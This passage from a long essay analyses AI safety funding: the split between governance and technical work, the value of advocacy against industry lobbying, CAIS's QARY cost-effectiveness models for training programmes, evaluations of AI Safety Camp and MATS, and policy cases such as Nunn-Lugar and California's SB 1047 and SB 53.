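| To a 501(c)(4) lobbying group | none found |

The one grant with "advocacy" in its title went to Global Shield. None of the three grants the writer first found was clearly for advocacy, since two went to research institutes and one to a training programme. The correction therefore refutes the claim that Coefficient hardly funds policy, but the narrower claim about lobbying groups mostly still holds. The writer knew of an exception to that narrower claim from the year before, a $3 million grant in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress.

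Counting grants also treats a small stipend and a large institutional grant as equal. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which reproduces the text of the grant to that institute, lists the grant at $11.5 million over two years. That grant alone is about 3.5% of the $324.3 million the fund's page now shows for 2025, nearly twice the share the writer found by counting all three grants.

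The list has also changed. Manifund found 189 grants for 2025 on the same page by autumn 2026, and another 43 in a second fund that also makes AI-related grants. Coefficient adds past grants late and sometimes moves or redates them. Some large grants have never appeared there, including more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which does technical work. Leaving out that money makes governance's share look larger than it is.

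Even with a complete list, funders could disagree about which projects count as governance. Coefficient Giving invited technical projects to its AI governance call, along with policy reports, legal analysis and academic research. All of these would count as governance if sorted by programme, but some would count as technical if sorted by activity.

### Whose money counts?

Funding is harder to split between governance and technical work than headcount is. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese updated in January 2025, puts 2024 funding at $111.2 million. It draws mainly on grant databases and lists totals by funder rather than by type of work. About $88 million came from philanthropic funders. The rest came from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI's grants for outside researchers and a fund set up by an industry group, all mainly for technical research.

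He also estimated what four companies spend on their own safety teams by multiplying the number of people on those teams by an average salary, then doubling the result to cover other costs. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low because companies have far more computing power than charities do. Their spending has very likely grown since then, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the companies' accounts.

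Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of the $88 million in philanthropic money went to technical work. Technical work would then have about $59 million and governance $29 million, so governance would be twice as neglected. Adding the $55 million from companies and the National Science Foundation would bring the technical total to $114 million, and governance would be almost four times as neglected.

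Counting government money can reduce governance's advantage. In 2023 the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which later became the AI Security Institute. A reader of McAleese's overview guessed that this came to about $20 million a year. If all of that counts as governance funding, the governance total is $49 million and its advantage falls to 2.3. But in McAleese's later headcount, the institute employs twice as many people on technical work as on governance, so most of the money might belong on the technical side.

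Technical alignment's lead over governance can be larger in money than in people because technical work often costs more per person. McAleese found from tax returns that Redwood's total spending was 3.3 times its wage bill. The ratio was 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then did mostly theoretical work. A field with equal numbers of experimenters and policy analysts could easily spend twice as much on the experimenters.

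None of these totals is precise. McAleese put Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving in 2024 at $63.6 million, while Coefficient reports $168 million in commitments for that year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Coefficient's includes security and field-building, and its commitments may cover several years. A donor who took the governance total from one source and the alignment total from the other could introduce an error larger than the actual difference in funding between the two fields.

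### Does opposing money make advocacy more valuable?

Dickens thinks most of AI companies' policy spending is counterproductive, because they mostly argue against safety regulation. He does count their spending on safety research as a contribution to the technical side.

Lobbying totals are large, but they measure different things. Eleven big technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about 340 times the $310,000 spent by the CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. However, the companies also lobby on taxes, competition law and much else. OpenAI spent $2.99 million, about ten times as much as the CAIS Action Fund, and the chipmaker Nvidia spent $4.95 million. Lobbying firms earned nearly $92 million from AI issues in the first three quarters of 2025, but more than 500 organisations were lobbying on AI and they didn't all want the same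 thing.

Campaign money is different because it helps elect candidates. Leading the Future, a political committee that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman has helped fund, has $125 million. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but a condition on the gift kept it out of the 2026 midterm elections.

Adding the companies' $105 million to the governance side of the earlier example would be a mistake. Neglectedness depends on how much money is already going towards a goal, and money spent against the goal doesn't use up any of the good opportunities to advance it. Including the $105 million would give governance $134 million against $114 million for technical work, making technical work appear more neglected. The companies' opposition should count under tractability instead, because it changes how much an extra dollar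 achieves.

More spending by opponents can raise or lower the effect of additional money for advocates, depending on which side is ahead. In a standard model of political contests, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If advocates spend $1 million and opponents spend $10 million, another $1 million from the advocates raises their chance of winning from 9.1% to 16.7%, or 7.6 percentage points. If opponents spend $100 million, the same addition raises it by only about one point. But if advocates already have $10 million, another $1 million adds 0.8 points when opponents spend $1 million and 2.1 points when they spend $5 million.

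AI safety groups are heavily outspent, so in this model industry lobbying makes another dollar of advocacy less valuable. By this logic, the size of the industry's budget, which advocates may cite as a reason to give, is also a reason to expect the gift to fail. Their argument is stronger for a group that has another advantage, such as public support, and needs only enough money to use it.

Supporters of a bill also face only the money spent against that bill, which may be much less than an industry's whole budget. Some provisions have no organised opponent. Green-Lowe reported that staff in at least five congressional offices he visited in December 2024 were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Telling them cost very little and didn't require outspending Nvidia.

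Two defeats show how hard it is to judge tractability from results. California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it after intense lobbying. In October 2025 the US Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to certain countries. Congressional negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. Dickens takes the near success of SB 1047 as a sign that a win isn't far off. He may be right, but opponents who can stop a bill at the last stage have little reason to spend heavily before then, and they could spend more if supporters did.

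### Who would do the work?

Even if governance or advocacy has too little money, more money helps only if someone can use it well. Room for more funding means the amount a field can take before its returns fall below those of the alternatives. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) separates this from how much money is coming, and includes a model in which others can try their own assumptions about both.

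Funding is growing much faster than the workforce. In 2025, the field had about $570 million in philanthropic funding and 864 people outside the large developers and government bodies, or around $660,000 per person. If the workforce then grew by a quarter and funding rose to the expected $1.85 billion, the 2026 figure would be about $1.7 million per person. Individual budgets won't necessarily grow as much, because some of the money covers several years or pays for computing power. Still, the increase suggests that people, at least in some roles, are becoming scarcer than money.

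Coefficient Giving agrees. It reported in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Its own main limit was staff time. It had cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, and it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after first discussing it.

Grantmakers are scarce on both sides. A former member of Coefficient's governance team, who left in 2026 to work on grantmaking strategy at the Astralis Foundation, guessed that the world has only 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. If the estimate is roughly right, each would have to direct $31 million to $62 million in 2026. Manifund reports that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give away $40 million, has about one staff member.

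He regularly saw governance proposals that were plausibly good enough either turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient paused its open call for governance proposals partly to free staff to look for new projects. His account is some of the best evidence that governance has room for more funding, because he read the proposals. However, he gave it while arguing that more people should become grantmakers, and he said only that the proposals were plausibly good enough, so we don't know how many would have passed a full investigation.

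Funders of advocacy may be short of expertise rather than time. Green-Lowe argues in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that the major funders employ mostly academic researchers, who don't see the value of political work. He wants funders to hire many more grantmakers with political experience. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has begun to add senior staff in Washington, announcing in September 2026 that it had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there.

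Junior applicants are plentiful. *A Map of Work Needed to Achieve Safe AI* reports 1,300 applicants for GovAI's winter fellowship in 2026, and mentions shortages of mentors and of organisations to take them on. On the technical side, the MATS research programme admits 4% to 7% of applicants. More fellowships would help some of these applicants, but each new fellow needs an experienced supervisor and a job afterwards.

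Advocacy seems to lack employers as well. One person in the UK with five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts reported finding only one or two suitable AI safety roles in six to twelve months of looking. This is only one case, but it fits Green-Lowe's count better than it fits a general shortage of people with political skills, since a field with so few advocacy organisations can't offer many jobs.

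New organisations need founders, and funders are now looking for them directly. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, the programme can provide from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient thinks that many staff at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. They would be well suited to founding technical laboratories, but would have a less obvious advantage in running a lobbying group, which depends on political contacts and experience.

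Both sides can also spend money without hiring many people, a laboratory on computing power and a campaign on advertising. One argument for political spending in 2026 was that it could absorb billions of dollars immediately, because the infrastructure already exists outside the field, whereas AI safety has only a few thousand people to do research. But the ability to spend a billion dollars quickly is little evidence of how much good the last hundred million would do. Similarly, more computing power won't help a laboratory much if it lacks good experiments to run.

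### When good projects are scarce

A field can have little money because donors have overlooked it or because it has few projects worth funding. S is small in both cases, but the next dollar is unusually valuable only if donors have overlooked the field.

In the earlier example, with budgets of $100 million for governance and $400 million for technical work, equal constants make the next governance dollar four times as valuable. But suppose governance has five good organisations that can each use $20 million well, and funders have already given them that much. The next governance dollar would have to go to a weaker group or go unspent. If technical teams still have $50 million of excellent proposals waiting, the next dollar does more good there, despite the larger budget.

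The Center for AI Policy closed after most of AI safety's institutional donors refused to fund it. Green-Lowe thinks the funders failed to appreciate political work, but they may have valued advocacy highly and judged that this particular group wasn't good enough. The refusals alone don't establish which explanation is right, and the answer matters for whether a similar group deserves money now.

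Green-Lowe makes a better argument from what he calls orphaned policies, which researchers have published but nobody has turned into a bill or taken to legislators. Their existence suggests that governance doesn't lack ideas. But a donor can't fund an idea until someone builds a team around it, so the first dollars might be better spent on finding a founder than on increasing the budgets of existing groups.

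If a shortage of grantmakers is the bottleneck, paying for another one can do more good than adding to the fund. Suppose a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and directs $20 million, a tenth of which would otherwise have stayed unspent. Hiring that person leads to an extra $2 million in grants, nearly seven times the cost. Adding $300,000 to the fund would achieve much less if nobody had time to assess more grants. The benefit of hiring shrinks if the unspent money would have gone to equally good projects a year later.

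Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in a small open funding round in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects. If all the winners came from the endorsed group, another 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million. A funder with hundreds of millions to spend could easily fund them all, but would still need organisations large enough to use the rest.

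## What does a dollar for training researchers buy?

Spending totals give S, the denominator of k/S. The numerator, k, depends on what extra money achieves. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, commissioned models that set out this calculation in full for training programmes, estimating how much useful research a programme causes per dollar.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field and at peak productivity. The scientist's topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is the study of keeping AI systems reliable when someone feeds them inputs designed to fool them. Weights convert everyone else's work into this unit:

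- type: a scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1
- ability: someone twice as good as the average machine learning researcher counts as 2
- relevance: research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off in a model) counts as 10, and topics that CAIS thinks have little to do with safety count as 0

The model covers 60 years for each participant. For every year, it multiplies the hours of research by these weights, by productivity at that career stage, by the chance that the person still works in AI, and by a discount for later research. It does this with and without the programme. Cost-effectiveness is the difference divided by the programme's cost in millions of dollars.

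In the simplest worked example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who starts in two years and continues until year 60. The programme leads them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and the group adds 11.6, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

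CAIS then used more realistic numbers for seven real or representative programmes and for two baselines in which a funder simply pays a researcher.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs caused | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
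| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

### A party against a fellowship

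The social event comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, nearly all because it cost less per person. The event cost about $15 per attendee, while the early steps of the student model imply roughly 110 Atlas participants at about $80,000 each. The benefit per person is almost the same, at a little under half a QARY for both. So the ranking depends on the claim that an evening at a conference benefits safety research as much per person as an intensive fellowship does.

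That claim comes from a few inputs. Many of the guests were professors, whom the model counts ten times as much as scientists, and guests can change their research straight away, while a high-school student can't. The model also assumes that the event raised the relevance of the average guest's research by a quarter, from 0.206 to 0.257. A reader who traced this number through the code found it surprisingly large for a social, and CAIS had counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes as a guest. If the real change were a hundredth of that, the event would score 290 and rank below undergraduate stipends.

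Nobody compared participants' research before and after the programmes. For the professional programmes, CAIS asked the organisers what they believed about participants' topics and adjusted the answers for consistency. It admits that this isn't a robust way to estimate such an important number. The student models have the same weakness. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its assumptions as first-pass guesses made after brief thought, and the Atlas organisers were too busy to supply any estimates. Switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000, while sizeable changes to wages, fixed costs or job prospects changed it by less than about a factor of three.

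The table also gives only averages, but a funder needs to know the value of the next dollar. Spending another $5,200 wouldn't bring in the same professors again. The model allows a rough marginal estimate for the workshop because CAIS also tested a version with $75,000 less in prize money. That version cost $35,000 and still produced 250 QARYs, so the last $75,000 bought only about 110 QARYs, or roughly 1,500 per $1 million. This is less than half the full workshop's average and about a fifth of the cheaper one's.

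### What the baselines leave out

Readers had trouble with the baselines too. One couldn't see how paying a scientist for one year could buy 84 years of research. In the model, this scientist is ten times as able as average and moves from an irrelevant topic to one with a weight of 10, which gives 100 before small deductions for time and productivity. The PhD student gets the same factor of 100, but is about half as productive as at the peak of a career, counts as a tenth of a scientist, and works for five years, discounted by about half on average. That gives 12.5, or less than nine with more exact inputs. Another reader asked why the scientist gets one year and the student five.

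The baseline assumes a scientist with ten times average ability, while the undergraduates in the student programmes have roughly average ability. The comparison therefore assumes that the funder can pick out exceptional people and the student group can't. With a scientist of average ability, the baseline falls from 170 to 17, and the student group beats it by a factor of eight instead of narrowly losing.

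Two other differences make the student programmes look better than the baselines. First, most of the research credited to the student programmes happens years after the funding stops, while the baselines count nothing after that point, even though a PhD student who has spent five years on trojans may well continue. Second, the student programmes' costs don't include the later research. In the worked example, each student costs $20,000 and goes on to do 1.16 years of a scientist's work. At the baseline's price of $500,000 a year, that work would cost an employer $580,000. If safety funders had to pay for it, the programme would produce about 1.9 QARYs per $1 million instead of 58. The original figure holds only if someone else pays, such as a university or an AI company.

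### Six years later for one year now

CAIS treats research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today. Over eight years, roughly the time a student entering the third year of college needs to finish a PhD, the value of a research year falls to 0.8^8, or 0.168, of its present value. One research year today is worth about six research years done eight years from now.

The argument for the discount is that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so early work attracts many later researchers. CAIS suggests that mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) might have 20% more researchers now if people had started it a year sooner. CAIS also considers a 30% discount plausible, which would make one year of work today worth about 17 later years. The growth in headcount described earlier gives the discount some independent support. Technical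 staff doubled in three years, so under logarithmic returns the value of one more researcher halved, a fall of about 21% a year.

Others think the best safety work will need more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. If research becomes 20% more valuable each year, a year of it today is worth 0.23 of a year of research done eight years from now. The two views differ by a factor of about 26, nearly as large as the gap between the student group and Atlas at the model's usual rate.

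In the worked example, the discount alone cuts the programme's score from 58 years of research to the equivalent of 2.9. In the full model, adding the discount along with productivity and the chance of leaving AI cuts the stipends' score from 18,000 to 340. The student group's score falls less, from 2,800 to 140, because some of its members are already PhD students and do research sooner.

The CAIS model treats short timelines only as a reason to raise the discount rate. A deadline is a harsher assumption because it gives no value to safety research done after dangerous AI systems arrive. The next table keeps the 20% discount rate, assumes constant productivity, and gives the value of one researcher's remaining career in present-day research years.

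| Research starts | No deadline | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| In 2 years | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| In 8 years | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

With five years left, someone who can start now keeps two-thirds of their value, someone who needs two years keeps half, and someone who needs eight keeps none. A funder with such timelines should prefer programmes for people who can already do research, and has little reason to fund high-school students unless they can contribute before finishing their education. The ranking of the student programmes moves the same way. The student group ranks first of the four at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

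### One new researcher for $12,000?

The QARY model's estimates are predictions, but AI Safety Camp has tried to measure its actual results. The camp is a part-time online programme, first held in 2018, in which newcomers join a small team working on a research lead's project. Its organisers commissioned the firm Arb Research to assess it, and during the ninth edition they reported a preliminary result of one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

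A former participant says in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that Arb mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they were doing now. He doubted that Arb had found everyone, since it had missed a later grant to his own team until he pointed it out. The organisers also asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them.

The assessment wasn't fully independent. The main evaluator, Sam Holton, had no connection with AI Safety Camp, but one of his colleagues had taken part in early editions, and the camp lists two founders of Arb among its successful alumni. But when Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, AI Safety Camp was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

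The assessment's main caveat, which she also quotes, is that the camp attracts people who already care about AI safety, so some who seem to have made a big step forward may not have needed the camp. The cost of producing a researcher who would not otherwise have become one must therefore be higher than the $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who went through the camp.

A critic on the same forum thread objected to counting researchers at all, arguing that a few people produce most of the valuable research. He looked for recent papers from camp projects and found two from 2022 or later, neither at a top conference. Linda, one of the organisers, replied that most of the value is in what people learn, and that alumni publish much more after they leave. Her point is fair, but the camp's contribution to those later papers is harder to isolate because the alumni have had other mentors and employers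 by then.

Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, had a different reason for turning it down. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps, but thought the research leads proposed for the newer edition were markedly worse, so he didn't want to rely on past results. An assessment of alumni can't settle that disagreement, because it measures only how earlier editions did on average.

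The camp costs little per participant, whatever its effect. In its funding request for an eleventh edition, the camp estimated that a full programme with stipends would cost $300,000 for more than 150 people, or about $2,000 each. MATS, a full-time research fellowship, gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a research manager. One person who had done both programmes guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper, and thought it worth funding for that reason even though MATS had done more for him.

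### Getting a job and needing the programme

When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported that it had supported 446 fellows in four years. It said about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field. In an earlier follow-up, MATS found that 61% of the scholars in its spring 2024 extension were in full-time AI safety work within five months.

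Other programmes advertise similar results. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters found neither a definition of such a role nor the number of graduates the percentage is based on. AI Safety Camp counts 43 alumni jobs and ten new organisations.

All of these figures measure placement, not counterfactual impact. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done without the program, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent alignment research with one. Scholars could give several answers, so between 24% and 37% might have done alignment research without MATS. In the same survey, 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.

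In another MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important number in her audit, since people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own. But the figure doesn't show that they would have succeeded, because a mentor and a reference may have mattered more to them than the money.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to her with a survey from about two years earlier, in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. But that figure combines "possibly", a weak answer, with "probably", and less than half of the alumni responded. A 2025 survey also relied on alumni who chose to take part. MATS describes the answers of those 123 alumni as evidence about the upper limit of its impact, because successful alumni are more likely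 to reply.

None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. The obvious comparison group is applicants who were narrowly rejected. Programmes already have these applicants' scores, and much of their later work history is on LinkedIn. Thomas-Walters proposes pooling these data across programmes and checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. If applicants who were narrowly rejected do almost as well as those who were narrowly accepted, the programme isn't adding much at the margin.

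MATS could do a version of this alone. Its summer 2026 round had about 2,200 applicants, of whom roughly 600 reached the last stage and 120 got offers. A simple comparison of 120 fellows with 120 applicants who narrowly missed out would reliably detect a gap of about 17 percentage points in employment. Detecting a smaller gap would take several rounds or several programmes.

An organiser from ML4Good, which runs training camps, doubts that a comparison at the cutoff would capture what matters. In his experience, the best three participants in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 together, and they are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her argument is reasonable for getting jobs but weaker for founding organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the research group Apollo Research, says it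 almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. If he is right, a comparison at the cutoff would miss one of MATS's largest effects.

Kidd raised a more practical objection to a stronger test, choosing by lottery among MATS's best applicants. Mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and he expects powerful AI within a few years, so he doesn't want to weaken even one class. Neither concern applies to looking up past applicants. Some programmes have started to respond. The audit prompted ML4Good to publish its response rate and full cost per outcome, and it hopes to add a comparison group for its next class. MATS has advertised for an analyst, and the advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, sets counterfactual, marginal impact as the standard for the work.

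### Who would have had the job?

Even a fellow who needed the programme may not add a researcher to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good, the programme changes who does the work but not how much gets done. Thomas-Walters found that no programme in her audit had published anything on whether this happens. She cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and a view that the field is mainly short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. If so, junior fellows are the people employers can most easily replace.

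The effects of the two questions multiply. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows get safety jobs. If 50 of them would have got there anyway, the programme is responsible for 30 of the placements. If half of those 30 jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good, the programme has added 15 researchers, and the cost per added researcher is more than five times the cost per placement. With the same fractions, AI Safety Camp's $12,000 to $30,000 per placement becomes $64,000 to $160,000 per added researcher. That may still be a good price for a career, but these fractions are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse.

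Kidd says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety work faster, which a placement rate doesn't measure. A founder of AI Standards Lab, which started as an AI Safety Camp project, guessed that without the camp he would have entered the field at least a year later. With CAIS's discount and no deadline, starting now instead of in a year is worth about 20% of a career. That rises to 30% with a five-year deadline and 41% with a three-year one. Short timelines therefore strengthen the case for programmes that speed up people who would have entered the field anyway, even though they make most student programmes look worse. None of these estimates includes the time programmes may save employers by screening candidates.

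### From researchers to risk

Suppose a grant does add a researcher. How much safer does that make the world? One widely discussed model answers in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. It assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%, that a workforce of 100,000 would reduce it by 20 percentage points, and that returns are logarithmic. With N people in the field, the total reduction is

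20% × ln(1 + N) ÷ ln(100,001)

With 350 people, one more reduces the risk by about 0.0049 percentage points, or 49 microdooms, over a career. The same formula implies that the first 350 people have already cut the risk by about ten percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. A funder who used the average would overvalue the next recruit by a factor of nearly six.

The field has grown since, so the answer has fallen:

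| People in the field | Microdooms from one more career |
|---|---|
| 350, the original input | 49 |
| 600, technical staff in 2025 | 29 |
| 1,100, all staff in 2025 | 16 |
| 3,000, a broader guess | 6 |

Using the 2025 headcount cuts the estimated value of a career to about a third of the original estimate. This result depends on assuming logarithmic returns to field size. If instead 10,000 people would reduce the risk by ten percentage points and each contributed equally, one more person would be worth 10 microdooms in a field of 350 and 11 in a field of 1,100.

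The headcount is the best-measured part of the model. The 20 points are an assumption, and the result is proportional to them, so if 100,000 people could achieve only two points, every row would be a tenth as large. The model also leaves out the chance that safety work does harm on balance, and it gives every recruit the same value. In a variant where a tenth of the workforce does 90% of the good, the mean is 286 microdooms and the median is 31, which suggests that finding a few exceptional people could matter more to a programme than its number of graduates.

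The conversion rate from QARYs to microdooms, which we would need to compare training with other interventions, varies tenfold with the researcher's assumed ability. A trojans researcher of average ability who starts today and stays for a full career produces about 45 QARYs under the 20% discount, and one with ten times that ability produces 450. The microdoom model values both careers at 16 microdooms, so one QARY is worth either 0.35 or 0.035 microdooms, and the student group's 140 QARYs per $1 million become either 49 microdooms or 5. At these rates, the $5,200 NeurIPS social would be worth between a third of a safety career and more than three, which is hard to believe and a good reason to distrust its QARY score.

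CAIS deliberately measured research labour rather than the effect on existential risk. It argued that organisers can influence and check how many people do research and on what, whereas measuring the effect on existential risk would require strong assumptions about how research makes AI safer. CAIS acknowledges that its measure gives no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, so someone who leaves a laboratory to advise a regulator counts as a loss. AI Safety Camp lists roughly $1.4 million in later grants for its projects. The largest share, $594,000, went to a project on policy for high-risk AI, and much of what that project achieved would have no value in QARYs.

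## What does a dollar for policy and coordination buy?

The benefit of a policy grant depends on whether it changes a decision by a legislature, agency or company, and whether that change makes AI safer. To quantify the benefit, a funder has to estimate each step between the grant and safer AI.

### The policy value chain

The estimate needs five inputs:

- C, the cost of the campaign
- Δp, how much the campaign raises the chance that a policy passes
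- e, the share of the policy's intended effect that remains after amendments and imperfect enforcement
- r, how far the policy would cut existential risk at full strength
- h, the chance that it does equal harm instead, as before

The expected value per dollar is then

Δp × e × r × (1 − 2h) ÷ C

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a $2 million campaign for a state AI safety law raises the law's chance of passing from 20% to 23%. Legislators weaken the law and the regulator is short of staff, so it has half its intended effect. At full strength, it would have cut the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 microdooms. The law also has a 20% chance of doing equal harm instead, for example by driving development to places with lower standards, so its expected benefit is multiplied by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The campaign therefore averts an expected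 0.03 × 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 9 microdooms, or 4.5 per $1 million.

| Change to the example | Microdooms per $1M |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| The campaign adds 0.3 points to the chance of passing instead of 3 | 0.45 |
| The law keeps only an eighth of its intended effect | 1.1 |
| A similar law would have passed two years later anyway | 0.9 |
| The chance of equal harm is 40% | 1.5 |
| The chance of equal harm is 60% | −1.5 |

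The fourth row assumes that the law's benefit is spread evenly over ten years, so passing it two years sooner gains a fifth of the total.

Nobody can observe Δp directly, because a bill passes or fails once and its supporters never see what would have happened without them. A researcher would need about 2,900 campaigns with the grant and as many without it to reliably detect a rise in the chance of passing from 20% to 23%. Funders therefore argue from individual cases, where they can at least trace who paid for what and who talked to whom.

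### A precedent from 1991

When the Soviet Union began to break up, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser's account of Open Philanthropy's early governance grants, describes how the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on preventing proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force on the danger of losing control of the Soviet arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where they presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and his colleagues.

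That same year, the two senators introduced a bill that Carter helped draft. The Nunn-Lugar programme gave former Soviet states hundreds of millions of dollars and technical help to decommission their stockpiles. By 2013 it had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 nuclear warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Even 1% of the credit would be worth a lot, since it would mean the foundations' money removed about 76 warheads. But their share is hard to estimate. Muehlhauser quotes a later account in which Carter and William Perry say the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. The report may have improved the bill or sped it up without causing it, which would put the grant closer to the fourth row of the table than to the first.

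Nunn-Lugar is also an example chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. The foundations and their peers funded many other task forces in those years, and a fair estimate of Δp would have to include the ones that achieved nothing. Muehlhauser cites it only to show that governance work can reduce a catastrophic risk on a large scale. He accepts that his organisation might never fund anything as good, because it is willing to back many failures for an occasional large success.

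The senators had an easier job than AI safety advocates in two respects. Hardly anyone doubted that fewer loose warheads would be good, so h was close to zero. The programme also spent public money on other countries' weapons, so no large American industry had to change its products.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 had both problems. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024 to cover AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them over severe harm.

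In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 included the CAIS Action Fund and Encode, a grassroots-style advocacy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both. Encode also received a larger grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, though it may have come too late for SB 1047. Both groups work on several issues, so even a full list of their grants wouldn't give the cost of this campaign.

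OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics what the state should do instead.

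Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, and Newsom signed it. Encode sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project, a group that works on state legislation. Large developers in California must now publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. These rules descend from SB 1047, but SB 53 leaves out that bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

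It is hard to know how much credit for SB 53 a funder of the SB 1047 campaign should claim. Suppose the fight over SB 1047 raised the chance of a weaker law passing the next year from 30% to 60%. Someone assessing the grant in late 2024 would have judged it a failure, while someone assessing it a year later, after SB 53 passed, would have credited it with that 30-percentage-point increase. The governor's advisers, the Secure AI Project, Wiener, and the companies that opposed the first bill and accepted the second also have good claims to credit. We can't determine which of them mattered because we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 without SB 1047.

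The defeat could also have hurt safety bills elsewhere. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, has argued that if even California can't sign a fairly modest safety bill, other policymakers may conclude that the case for one is weak. But the opposite seems to have happened in New York. Neyman (2025) recounts in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that after the veto, state assemblyman Alex Bores made AI safety his first priority and sponsored the RAISE Act.

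The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed required the largest developers to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents. It also forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring a hundred people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed a different version in December 2025, after negotiations that Neyman had warned might weaken the bill.

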